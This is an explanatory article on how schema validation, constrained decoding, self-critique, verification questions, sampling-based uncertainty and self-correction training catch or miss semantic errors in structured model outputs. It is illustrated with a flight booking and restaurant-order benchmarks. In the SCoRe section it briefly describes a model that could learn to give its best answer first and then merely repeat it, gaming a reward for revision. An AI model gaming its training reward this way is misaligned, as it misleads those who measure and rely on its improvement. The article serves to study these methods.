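# Self-critique, pairwise critique and human-augmented critique for catching semantic errors in language model outputs

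## What is a semantic error, and how can a critique catch one?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. Other programs increasingly take its output as their input, which requires the output to have a fixed form, such as a record with named fields that a database can store. Schema validation automatically checks that the required fields are present and hold values of the right type, but it does not check whether the values are true. A semantic error is an error of meaning in a well-formed output, which can be a false statement, a contradiction, or content that does not fit the request or its context. A critique states what is wrong with an output, and ideally where and why.

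Suppose a travel agency uses a language model to turn emails into booking records. A customer writes that she wants to fly to Vienna the day before a trade fair opens there. The model returns a record with every required field, but three of the values are wrong.

The departure date in the record, 18 March, is a factual error, meaning a statement that does not match the world. The fair opens on 12 March this year, so the customer needs to fly on the 11th; 18 March would have been right for last year's fair. The total is a logical inconsistency. The record lists €310 for the flight, €45 for a bag and €20 for the seat, which add up to €375, but it gives the total as €395. The items and the total cannot all be right, whatever the true prices are. The seat, 14A, is an example of contextual incoherence. It exists and conflicts with nothing else in the record, but it is by the window, and the customer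 had asked for an aisle seat in an email the week before because of a bad knee. All three values pass schema validation, since 18 March is a date, 395 is a number and 14A is in the format airlines use for seats.

If the record went straight to the customer, she would probably notice the window seat and write back, but often no person reads it. An agent is a language model that does a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and each step builds on the results of earlier ones. So one step reserves a hotel room from 18 March, another charges €395, and a third messages a colleague in Vienna about when to be at the airport. Correcting the date in the record afterwards does not undo the reservation, the charge or the message.

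Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and exchange messages. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, some evidence contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often a passed-on error leads to failure. It is reasonable to infer that an error does more harm when it leads to an irreversible payment, but these data do not measure that, because none of the runs changed anything in an outside system.

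An error can pass from one step to the next without any failure signal. *SHIELDA* (2025), which presents a scheme for handling failures in agent workflows, cites a case in which an image detector labelled a tomato as an apple and the planner then carried out the wrong task. In the chains of agents that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, each agent receives everything the earlier ones wrote, so it can improve on their work but is also exposed to their mistakes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that a score for the final answer alone does not show whether agents improved on earlier work or took on its mistakes.

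### Critique, revision and the abilities they need

The usual remedy is a loop in which a model generates an output, a critic critiques it, and a reviser, often the original model, writes a new output using the critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps as mappings. With Q for the request, A for the output and C for the critique, generation is Q → A, critique is Q, A → C, and revision is Q, A, C → A′. Some systems skip the critique and ask directly for a better output, which saves a step but leaves no written criticism to check.

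For the loop to work, somebody has to detect that something is wrong, locate it, and repair it. Any one of these abilities can fail while the other two are in good order:

- Detection fails if the critic reads the booking record and passes it. The same critic might have picked out the seat at once on being told that one field was wrong, and choosing an aisle seat would have been no trouble.
- Location fails if the critic notices that the charges do not add up and blames the bag. The reviser raises the bag fee from €45 to €65, and the sum now comes to €395. The contradiction has gone, the total is still wrong, and a correct price has become a false one. Any later check of the arithmetic will pass.
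- Repair fails if the critic rightly reports that 18 March belongs to last year's fair and the reviser, with no information about this year's, puts in 4 March.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the system changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

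Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection and correction separately, using 500 of the more complex problems from a set of grade-school arithmetic questions. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but fixed only 45 when asked to check and correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 and fixed 43. A model can fix more solutions than it recognises as wrong because it can solve a problem afresh and reach the right answer without finding the mistake. These are old models and school problems. The detection figures are also generous, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.

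Li also told each model which step was wrong, based on the model's own guess. Fixes fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Haiku. They rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 for a third model, DeepSeek, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three. The DeepSeek numbers are too small to be reliable. The other two results are consistent with the bag fee example, where confidently pointing to the wrong place did more damage than giving no location.

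A critique is itself an output and can contain errors. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) sorts faulty critiques into types, including those that object to a sentence with nothing wrong in it, those that misdescribe a real flaw, and those that propose a change that introduces a new problem. The first type is a false alarm. If the critic objects to the charge for the bag, which the customer did order, a reviser who accepts the objection will delete a correct charge.

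### Who criticises, and with what information

In self-critique, a model criticises its own output. The booking model gets its record back with an instruction to look for mistakes. In pairwise critique, one agent criticises another agent's output. The agency's accounting agent, for example, might check the record before any money is transferred. In human-augmented critique, a person works with a model to write, check or act on the criticism. A clerk might go through a model's list of suspect fields, strike out the false alarms and ring the customer about the rest.

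"Pairwise" here refers to two agents, one that writes and one that criticises. The word also commonly means comparing two outputs side by side. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran knockout tournaments in which a model repeatedly chose the better of two answers until one was left. Such a comparison picks a winner but need not identify a fault, and both outputs can share the same error. For example, two booking records can both wrongly put the customer at the window.

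Which errors a critic can catch depends at least as much on the information it has as on who the critic is. A critic can catch the wrong total from the record alone. To catch the wrong seat, it needs last week's email, and to catch the wrong date, it needs either the fair's current calendar or prior knowledge of the date. A second agent that receives only the record and the latest email cannot catch the wrong seat, however capable it is. In one of the set-ups in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), the reviewer of a customer-service agent receives the conversation so far, the agent's policy and a description of its tools, which is exactly what the agent has when it acts. The reviewer has no access to the database or to a reference answer. It can notice something the agent overlooked, but if a fact is missing from the conversation, the reviewer can use it only if it already knows it.

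This is close to the distinction between intrinsic and external feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use "intrinsic self-correction" for a model's attempt to correct its answer using only its own capabilities. They count feedback from people, other models, tools or knowledge sources as external. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) first separates human from automated feedback, then divides automated feedback by whether it comes from the model itself or from outside. Under both schemes, a critique from a different model is external even if that model has read only the same emails. Such a critique may offer a different judgement but no new evidence about when the fair opens.

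If the agency supplies the fair's calendar only at the critique stage, the date will improve, but the critique may not deserve the credit, because the model could have used the calendar to write the record correctly in the first place. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this kind of set-up an unfair test of correction, because the first attempt was weaker than it needed to be.

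### Is checking easier than producing?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model capable of intrinsic self-correction did not give the right answer to begin with. The standard reply, in the words of Saunders and colleagues, is that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". For example, filling in a Sudoku grid can be painstaking, while checking a completed one takes seconds, as Basu and Sabin (2026) explain in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It had not been publicly resolved by late November 2026, though most computer scientists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check.

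Even then, a task that is easy to check in theory may not be easy for a given model to check. Song and colleagues measured the advantage directly. They had a model produce many answers, had the same model judge them, and kept only those it rated well:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved four-by-four sudoku puzzles in about 9% of attempts. Of the answers it kept after checking them, about 26% were right, a gap of 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing from checking. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that checking the answer adds no new information.

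Newer evidence makes the trivia result look too simple. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted the true one in 80% of cases and rejected a false one in 88%. They describe three stages: a model can neither produce nor check a fact that its training text barely covers, can check but not reliably produce one with somewhat more coverage, and can do both with plenty of coverage. Old lottery numbers never fully reached the last stage for any year. Coverage of a small trade fair in Vienna might be closer to that of the lottery numbers than to that of the basketball scores.

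The disagreement with Song's group probably comes partly from the age of the models and partly from the source of the wrong answers. Davidson's group supplied the false scores, whereas the model in Song's experiment evaluated wrong answers it had just produced, which are presumably the ones it rates as most plausible.

Models can even be worse at checking an answer than at producing one. When Davidson and colleagues taught open models a set of invented facts and then retrained them with new answers, the models produced the new answer on request but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Current commercial models showed a milder version of this with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given position if that song had held the position in a neighbouring week. By the same mechanism, a booking model could give the right opening date when asked and still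 approve a record with last year's date.

Results in mathematics are somewhat encouraging. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard problems step by step, and each judged steps correctly more often than it had produced correct steps. This is a low bar, though, because a checker that approved every step would have scored the same as the share of steps that were correct. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and concluded that recognising errors had proved easier than avoiding them only where checking was exceptionally easy, as with a list of names that a model can verify one at a time. A booking record is partly like such a list, because a critic can check the date without looking at the seat but has to check the total against the other charges.

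### Origins

The idea has roots in psychology and computer science. Psychologists have long distinguished recall from recognition (coming up with a name versus picking it from a list), and computer scientists have studied finding versus checking since the early 1970s. Three AI safety proposals from 2018 (debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling) all involved AI systems helping people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI took a step in that direction by training models to write critiques for human evaluators. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method from Madaan and colleagues, a single model generates, criticises and revises its output without human involvement. Later that year Huang and colleagues reported that models without outside feedback struggled to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. In a 2024 survey,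 Kamoi and colleagues identified critique as the bottleneck, because models could generally revise well with reliable feedback but had trouble producing it for their own work.

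## What does schema validation miss?

A schema sets out the form a record must have. The one below would suit the travel agency's bookings. It uses JSON, a common text format for named fields and their values.

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["departure_date", "charges", "total", "seat"],
  "properties": {
    "departure_date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d{2}-\\d{2}$"},
    "charges": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}},
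    "total": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "seat": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^\\d{1,2}[A-F]$"}
  }
}
```

A record passes if it has all four fields, the date is written as four, two and two digits, the charges and the total are numbers no lower than zero, and the seat is a row number followed by a letter from A to F. A total of "€395" in quotation marks fails because it is text. A departure on 31 February passes because the schema checks only the number of digits in each part of the date.

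*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft specification of the format, forbids rules that depend on anything except the schema and the record. Most rules also check only one place in the record at a time, which keeps validation fast. So the validator, the program that applies these rules, cannot look up when the fair opens or read last week's email, and no standard rule lets it add up the charges and compare the result with the total. A developer can tighten the schema with upper limits or lists of permitted values, which will catch a seat in row 99 of a small aircraft but will not help to choose between two seats that both exist.

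### Rejecting afterwards and blocking in advance

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to let the model generate freely, run the validator, and ask the model again if the record fails. No invalid record reaches the next step, but the model may never produce a valid one, and every retry requires another call.

Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A constrained decoder sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a valid record to zero, then picks from the rest. At the total in the booking record, the decoder permits digits but blocks the quotation mark and the euro sign. After the 3, it permits both 7 and 9, so the model's probabilities still determine whether the total is €375 or €395.

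Every record that a model completes in this way is valid. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new model with this feature followed the schema in 100% of its tests with complex schemas, compared with less than 40% for an older model. The company's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, gives two exceptions: the model may refuse a request for safety reasons or reach its length limit partway through the record.

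The guide also warns that the values can be wrong, and that a model may invent them if the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI makes every field required, so if an email does not mention a bag, the model still has to enter something for it unless the developer has allowed an empty value. Google's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for its Gemini models, tells developers to check the values in their own code.

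Constrained decoding does repair a value when only its type is wrong. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, the models produced valid output in 79% to 100% of the tasks, and with it they did so in all of them. Two models had written receipt prices as text, and the prices were correct once the decoder forced the models to write numbers.

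Another task called for a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search under every condition, which the schema allowed because its minimum was one action. A slightly larger model produced both actions under constraint and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have forced the smallest model to add an email, but it could not have ensured that the email made sense.

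### How often are valid outputs wrong?

The largest comparison, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026), gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in their answers with a reference answer. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 documents converted from page images to text, and 115 meeting transcripts. The models therefore did not have to interpret images or sound.

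On the Wikipedia paragraphs, the median model followed the schema 97.5% of the time, but even the best model, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0% of the values exactly right. The highest share of exactly correct values was 67.2% on the page images and 23.7% on the meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 returned a valid record for 99.97% of the Wikipedia questions, but an entirely correct record for only 48.6%.

These figures overstate how often the models made errors that matter. On a question about whether two film directors have the same nationality, a model scores zero for a value if it writes "United States" where the reference has "American". A model also gets no credit for listing the right names in a different order. A record that violates the schema scores zero on all its values, and so does an answer to a Wikipedia question with too many missing or surplus fields. Singh's group also switched off the models'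 step-by-step reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, because companies often run this kind of extraction without it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on the transcripts, scored 23.7%. It returned valid records for 86% of the transcripts, so even in those records only about 28% of the values matched. A softer score, which gives partial credit for shared words, raises its result to 46.4%, which gives a rough idea of how much the strictness matters. But the softer score still gives nothing for "United States", and it gives some credit for real mistakes, such as when a model returned "25 to 35" for a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35. Singh and colleagues show examples of real errors and harmless rewordings, but they do not count how many misses were of each kind.

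They work for the company behind Interfaze-Beta, a model that came sixth overall in the test. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the absolute scores are probably outdated.

A smaller study avoids exact matching by having people read the outputs. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) took 100 schema-valid records that GPT-5-nano had extracted from web pages. Three of the researchers checked every value against the page. They changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), added 23 and removed 44. Only 23 of the 100 records needed no edits.

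This is not quite an error rate either, because the rules required the checkers to replace paraphrases with the page's own wording, so some of the 272 values were true. But the checkers also started from the model's draft, which makes plausible mistakes easy to miss. Brach and colleagues do not report how often the checkers agreed with each other. A newer model, GPT-5.6, followed the schema in all 100 cases and scored 0.595 out of 1 for similarity to the corrected values, slightly below GPT-5-nano's 0.640. The comparison favours GPT-5-nano, since the corrected values began as its draft.

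### OrderBench: valid orders that a kitchen should not cook

A mistake in a restaurant order can do harm sooner than an extraction error in a database, because the order goes straight to the kitchen. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Yin Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a set of 300 restaurant orders based on a menu of seven products. For each order, a model had to return the items, any allergies or dietary rules the customer mentioned, and a decision to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject it as unsafe. The set has 30 orders of each of ten types, from simple requests to requests for dishes that aren't on the menu or that conflict with the customer's allergy.

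Four models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. An order counted as a semantic success if the decision and every detail matched the reference answer. An unsafe acceptance was an accepted order that conflicted with an allergy or diet, or included something not on the menu. Each cell in the table gives the prompt-only result first and the enforced-schema result second.

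| Model | Valid schema (%) | Semantic success (%) | Unsafe acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 / 100 | 83.0 / 81.3 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 / 100 | 31.3 / 30.7 | 15.0 / 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 / 100 | 31.7 / 36.0 | 13.3 / 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7 / 100 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 45.0 / 41.7 |

With the schema enforced, all the orders were valid. The two smallest models also accepted somewhat fewer unsafe orders, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in semantic success were too small to distinguish from chance, except for Gemma's rise from 0% to 2%. Gemma unsafely accepted 125 orders, or 41.7% of the total. Unsafe acceptances occurred in only five of the ten types, which made up 150 orders, so Gemma unsafely accepted 83% of the orders in those types.

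With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS made the right decision in all but 4 of the 300 orders but failed on 56, so at least 52 of its failures combined the right decision with a wrong detail. Some of those errors are harmless, because leaving out a default size counts as a failure. All four models are open, and small or old by the standards of late 2026. Yin Li warns against reading the rates as estimates for a real restaurant.

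One of the orders was "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The correct record has two lines, one for a bowl with avocado and one for a plain bowl. Qwen3, with the schema enforced, returned a single line with a quantity of two and avocado added. Two is a permitted quantity, the bowl is on the menu, avocado is a permitted addition, and the number of bowls is right. The record is internally consistent, so finding the error requires comparing it with the words "only one" in the order. With the schema enforced, the four models together got 19.2% of orders of this type right, the lowest share of the ten types.

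### When enforcing the schema hides an error

Invalid output signals an error, but enforcing a schema can remove that signal. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured this effect. Three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 12.0% of the answers were valid and right, 49.5% were valid and wrong, and 38.5% were invalid. With the schema enforced, 11.0% were valid and right and 88.9% were valid and wrong. The share of usable answers hardly changed, but a program that retried on invalid output would have retried more than a third of the answers without enforcement and almost none with it.

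The models also solved fewer problems under constraint. If the format is ignored, 19.7% of their answers were correct with the prompt alone and 11.0% with the schema enforced. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* offers an explanation based on how much probability the model had given to the permitted tokens. If these had a combined probability of *m*, the decoder divides the probability of each one by *m* so that they add up to 1 again:

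new probability of a permitted token = old probability ÷ *m*

When *m* is close to 1, the constraint changes almost nothing. When it is close to 0, the model was about to write something else, perhaps the first line of a calculation, and the decoder forces a continuation that was very unlikely under the model. The remedy in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) is to let the model write a free draft first and then fill in the schema with the draft in its context. For a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of valid and correct answers to grade-school maths problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. Ray had a similar result in a smaller trial, where 40.7% of answers were right when the model solved the problem before formatting the answer, against 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

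Ray's clearest case is a calendar task with 200 requests, in which a model had to enter a meeting's date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All of its records fit the schema with or without enforcement, but the share with the right content fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. Only the duration was wrong in 102 of the 104 failures. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute meeting. It is unclear why almost all the errors were in the duration.

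Chavan's small models, by contrast, became more accurate under constraint. Many of their errors had been type errors, which a decoder can fix, whereas the calendar records had none to begin with. Even in Ray's study, one of the three models in the main test gained accuracy, and its score depended on which decoding software Ray used. Larger models seem to lose little. The differences for GPT-OSS and Qwen3 on OrderBench could be chance, and when Singh's group enforced the schema for three commercial models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The loss of accuracy may therefore mainly affect small models, though a 3-billion-parameter model still showed it and nobody has established at what size it ends.

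### What ordinary code can catch

Ordinary code can catch many semantic errors without a person or model reviewing the output. A few lines can add up charges, check that a return flight comes after the outbound one, or look up a dish in a menu. On OrderBench, the four models made a total of 193 unsafe acceptances with the schema enforced, and 111 of them came from orders for a dish or an addition that the menu did not have. When a customer asked for a classic burger with pineapple, for example, Qwen3 accepted the pineapple as an extra. A menu lookup would catch that error, but it would miss one where the model replaced a missing dish with a different one from the menu.

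Code can also compare the customer's allergies with the allergens in each dish, but only if the model has recorded them. If a customer with a peanut allergy asks for satay noodles and the model doesn't record the allergy, the code has nothing to compare the noodles with. Yin Li recommends blocking any order that fails such a check and, when safety is at stake, asking the customer instead of letting the program repair the order.

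Rules about single values are cruder. A two-hour limit would have caught the 180-minute meeting with Leo, but it would also reject every real three-hour meeting. Any rule also covers only mistakes that somebody anticipated.

The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests running the fastest checks first, so that a record with an impossible date is rejected before any database lookup. A language model check comes last, to catch errors that no rule describes, such as a label of "highly positive" on a clearly negative review. Some newer decoders apply rules about meaning while the model is writing, but *AGDecode* (2026), which presents one, describes this as much more complex and slower than enforcing the form alone.

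The mismatched total is the easiest error in the booking record for code to catch. The charges add up to €375 but the total is €395, and code can compare the two using only the record. This check does not show which figure is wrong, and it will raise a false alarm if the customer has a discount that the list of charges leaves out.

Checking the date takes more preparation. If the record names the fair and the agency has a calendar of fairs, code can test whether the customer leaves before the fair opens on 12 March, and reject a departure on 18 March. Without the calendar, code can only compare the dates within the record, so it will accept a trip whose outbound and return dates are both a week late. Even with the calendar, a departure on 5 March would pass. To require 11 March, the code would need the customer's request to travel exactly one day before the opening, which is in a sentence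 of her email.

Checking the seat requires understanding the customer's email from last week, where she stated her preference. Code can look up that 14A is a window seat, but a search of the email for "aisle" would match both "an aisle seat, please" and "anything but the aisle". If her customer profile had a field for seat preference, code could check the seat with one comparison. But a person or a model would have had to read the email to fill in that field, and could have made the mistake at that step.

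## How does a model critique and revise its own output?

Catching the wrong seat requires checking the record against last week's email. The simplest way is to prompt the model that wrote the record again and have it do the check, since self-critique doesn't need a second model.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out a version of the critique loop that many later methods build on, with a different prompt for each step:

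```
draft = model(writing instructions, request)
repeat up to 4 times:
    critique = model(critique instructions, request, draft)
    if the critique meets the stopping rule: leave the loop
    draft = model(revision instructions, request,
                  all drafts and critiques so far)
return draft
```

Each set of instructions includes a few examples of the task done well. Apart from the instructions and examples, the critique prompt contains only the request and the latest draft. The revision prompt also includes the whole history so that the model can avoid repeating an earlier mistake. In the booking example, the request has to include both emails.

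Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques to be specific, meaning that they point to particular words in the draft, and actionable, meaning that they propose a change. "The total is 395 but the charges add up to 375, so add them up again" meets both criteria, whereas a generic critique such as "Improve the accuracy of the record" meets neither. How much this matters depends on the task. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a review to express the opposite opinion, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. When it had to make programs faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so most of the result did not depend on the critique.

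The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds or on a signal in the critique, such as a score or the words "no errors found". Stopping on a signal saves model calls, but it lets a poor critic end the loop too early. On grade-school maths problems, ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, but a quarter of all its solutions were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Its accuracy went from 74.8% to 75.0% after revision.

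GPT-4 gained far more on a task that asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, where its score rose from 15 to 45. The critic can find a missing concept by comparing the sentence with the list, but a faulty calculation can read as smoothly as a correct one. Free-form critique therefore suits omissions and mismatches that show when the draft is compared with the request. In the booking record, it has a good chance of catching the window seat error. It will catch the wrong total if the model adds up the charges, but it will probably miss the wrong date because the date looks reasonable.

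These gains are probably overstated. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that weak prompts for the first drafts left unusual room for improvement. Also, on several of the seven tasks, the score measured how often people or GPT-4 preferred the revised text, not whether it was true.

### Questions answered without the draft

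A model that can see its own draft tends to repeat what the draft says. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gets round this by hiding the draft at the point where the model checks its facts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
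3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago. So it had the fact but had not used it. In a test with lists of this kind, only about 17% of the names that the model Llama 65B gave were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. (The two figures measure different things, since "Chicago" is a correct answer about a name that should not have been on the list.)

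The clearest results come from short biographies, where an automatic fact-checker could support 55.9% of the facts in the first drafts. That share rose to 60.8% when the model answered its questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7% when it answered each one separately with the draft hidden. Also prompting the model to explicitly compare each answer with the draft gave the largest gain, raising the share to 71.4%.

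The biographies also became shorter, from 16.6 facts on average to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the supported shares suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. The lists lost a larger share of their correct content. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but right names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. Deleting a doubtful sentence is often acceptable in a biography, but a booking record must include a departure date, so the model has to replace a doubtful date with something else.

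For the booking, step 2 might produce the question "On which day does the fair open this year?" If the model has learned this year's date but defaulted to last year's, it will answer 12 March, and step 4 will find the conflict. If it has learned only last year's date, it will answer 19 March, confirming the wrong departure on the 18th. The method suits facts that the model can recall when asked directly. It can also check the total ("What do 310, 45 and 20 add up to?"), and the seat if the prompt for that question includes the emails but not the record. Dhuliawala's group gave the model no documents or search engine in step 3, though they expected these to help.

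Open questions worked slightly better as checks than yes-or-no questions such as "Is 18 March the right day to fly?", because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times instead of having it write a critique. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different outputs. The answers should agree if the model has learned a fact well and vary if it is guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) links such guessing to training that rewards a fluent answer over declining to answer.

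In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia-style passages, then 20 further versions of each. In their best variant, a language model receives a sentence from the original passage with each of the 20 versions in turn, and labels the sentence as supported or unsupported by that version. The sentence's score is the share of versions that do not support it.

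People had checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 at finding the sentences with errors, on a scale where a random ranking would score 73 and a perfect one 100. It scored 53.2 on the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that weren't wholly invented, where a random ranking would score 29.7. Each passage had about eight sentences, so checking a passage took about 160 yes-or-no questions on top of the 20 extra versions. Four versions did nearly as well as 20 at ranking whole passages by accuracy.

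Comparing answers is easy when they are dates, but harder when they are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" look different and mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. In the simpler version of the method, *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the semantic entropy is

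entropy = −(sum over all groups of *p* × ln *p*)

Suppose the booking model fills in the departure date ten times and writes 11 March five times, 18 March three times and 4 March twice. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten dates were the same, the entropy would be 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored only 0.69. The step that sorts answers into groups can also make mistakes. In one case, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups, which led to a correct answer being wrongly flagged.

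The formula measures only how much the model's answers vary, not whether they are correct. If last year's date dominates what the model has learned, it may write 18 March all ten times. The entropy is then 0, just as it would be if the model consistently gave the right date. Taking a thousand samples would not help, because it would only estimate more precisely what the model tends to write. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect errors a model makes consistently, such as those learned from false statements in its training text.

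Sampling works best for catching slips and guesses. If the model adds up the charges ten times and gets €375 in nine of them, the €395 in the record stands out. If the prompt leaves out last week's email, the seat may come out as 14A, 14C or 22F, which suggests that the prompt doesn't specify the seat. This disagreement flags the field but doesn't explain the problem or provide a better value, so the agency still has to ask the customer or look for the missing email.

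### Training a model to correct itself

All the methods so far use existing models unchanged. An obvious way to improve the models is to train them further (fine-tune them) on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of competition maths problems.

Before any such training, the model solved 52.6% of the problems at the first attempt. After being told to correct any errors and rewrite its solutions, it got only 41.4% right. The revision corrected about 10% of the answers that were initially wrong, but made about 30% of the initially right answers wrong.

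Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers brought a small gain in accuracy, from 52.4% to 54.2%. The researchers then added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave good work alone. With these pairs, the model corrected none of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones, so accuracy was 55.0% both before and after revision. They also found that a model trained on a fixed set of mistakes got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own, which had changed during training.

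SCoRe trains a model to revise its own answers through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model attempts each problem twice, and both attempts come from its current version, so it practises on its own latest mistakes. The first stage of training rewards the second attempt and penalises the first for straying from what the original model would have written. Without this penalty, the model could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

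After SCoRe training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The paper reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, but 11.2 of those points come from eliminating the drop in accuracy that revision caused before training. The model also writes no critique before its second solution.

In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a method called SCRIT to train a model to write the critique as well, using examples it had produced itself. Qwen2.5-72B often approved wrong solutions step by step, which they call "rubber-stamping", so they gave it a correct solution to the same problem to refer to while it criticised the other solution. The model then checked whether its proposed correction held up, and 51% of the critiques passed. For the final training, the researchers removed the correct solution from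 the prompt so that the model had to learn to criticise without it.

The trained model corrected 50.0% of deliberately wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. On its own solutions, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, and most of the gain came from one of the eight tests. Tang and colleagues also tried having the model insert errors into correct solutions and learn to find them. They took the idea from CriticGPT, OpenAI's code reviewer, for which people had inserted the bugs. This method did worse because the model kept inserting the same simple mistakes.

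*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needed far fewer training examples, only 1,730. Its models write out long reasoning before they answer and often seem to reconsider as they go. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model produced no informative critiques when asked to criticise a finished solution, and the 32-billion-parameter model produced them in 8.5% of cases. To create the training examples, stronger models were told whether each answer was right and then wrote critiques, and Xu's group kept a revision only if it reached the correct answer. The trained model runs a loop like Self-Refine's. In each round it receives the question and a summary of its last solution, and it stops when its critique rates the answer correct.

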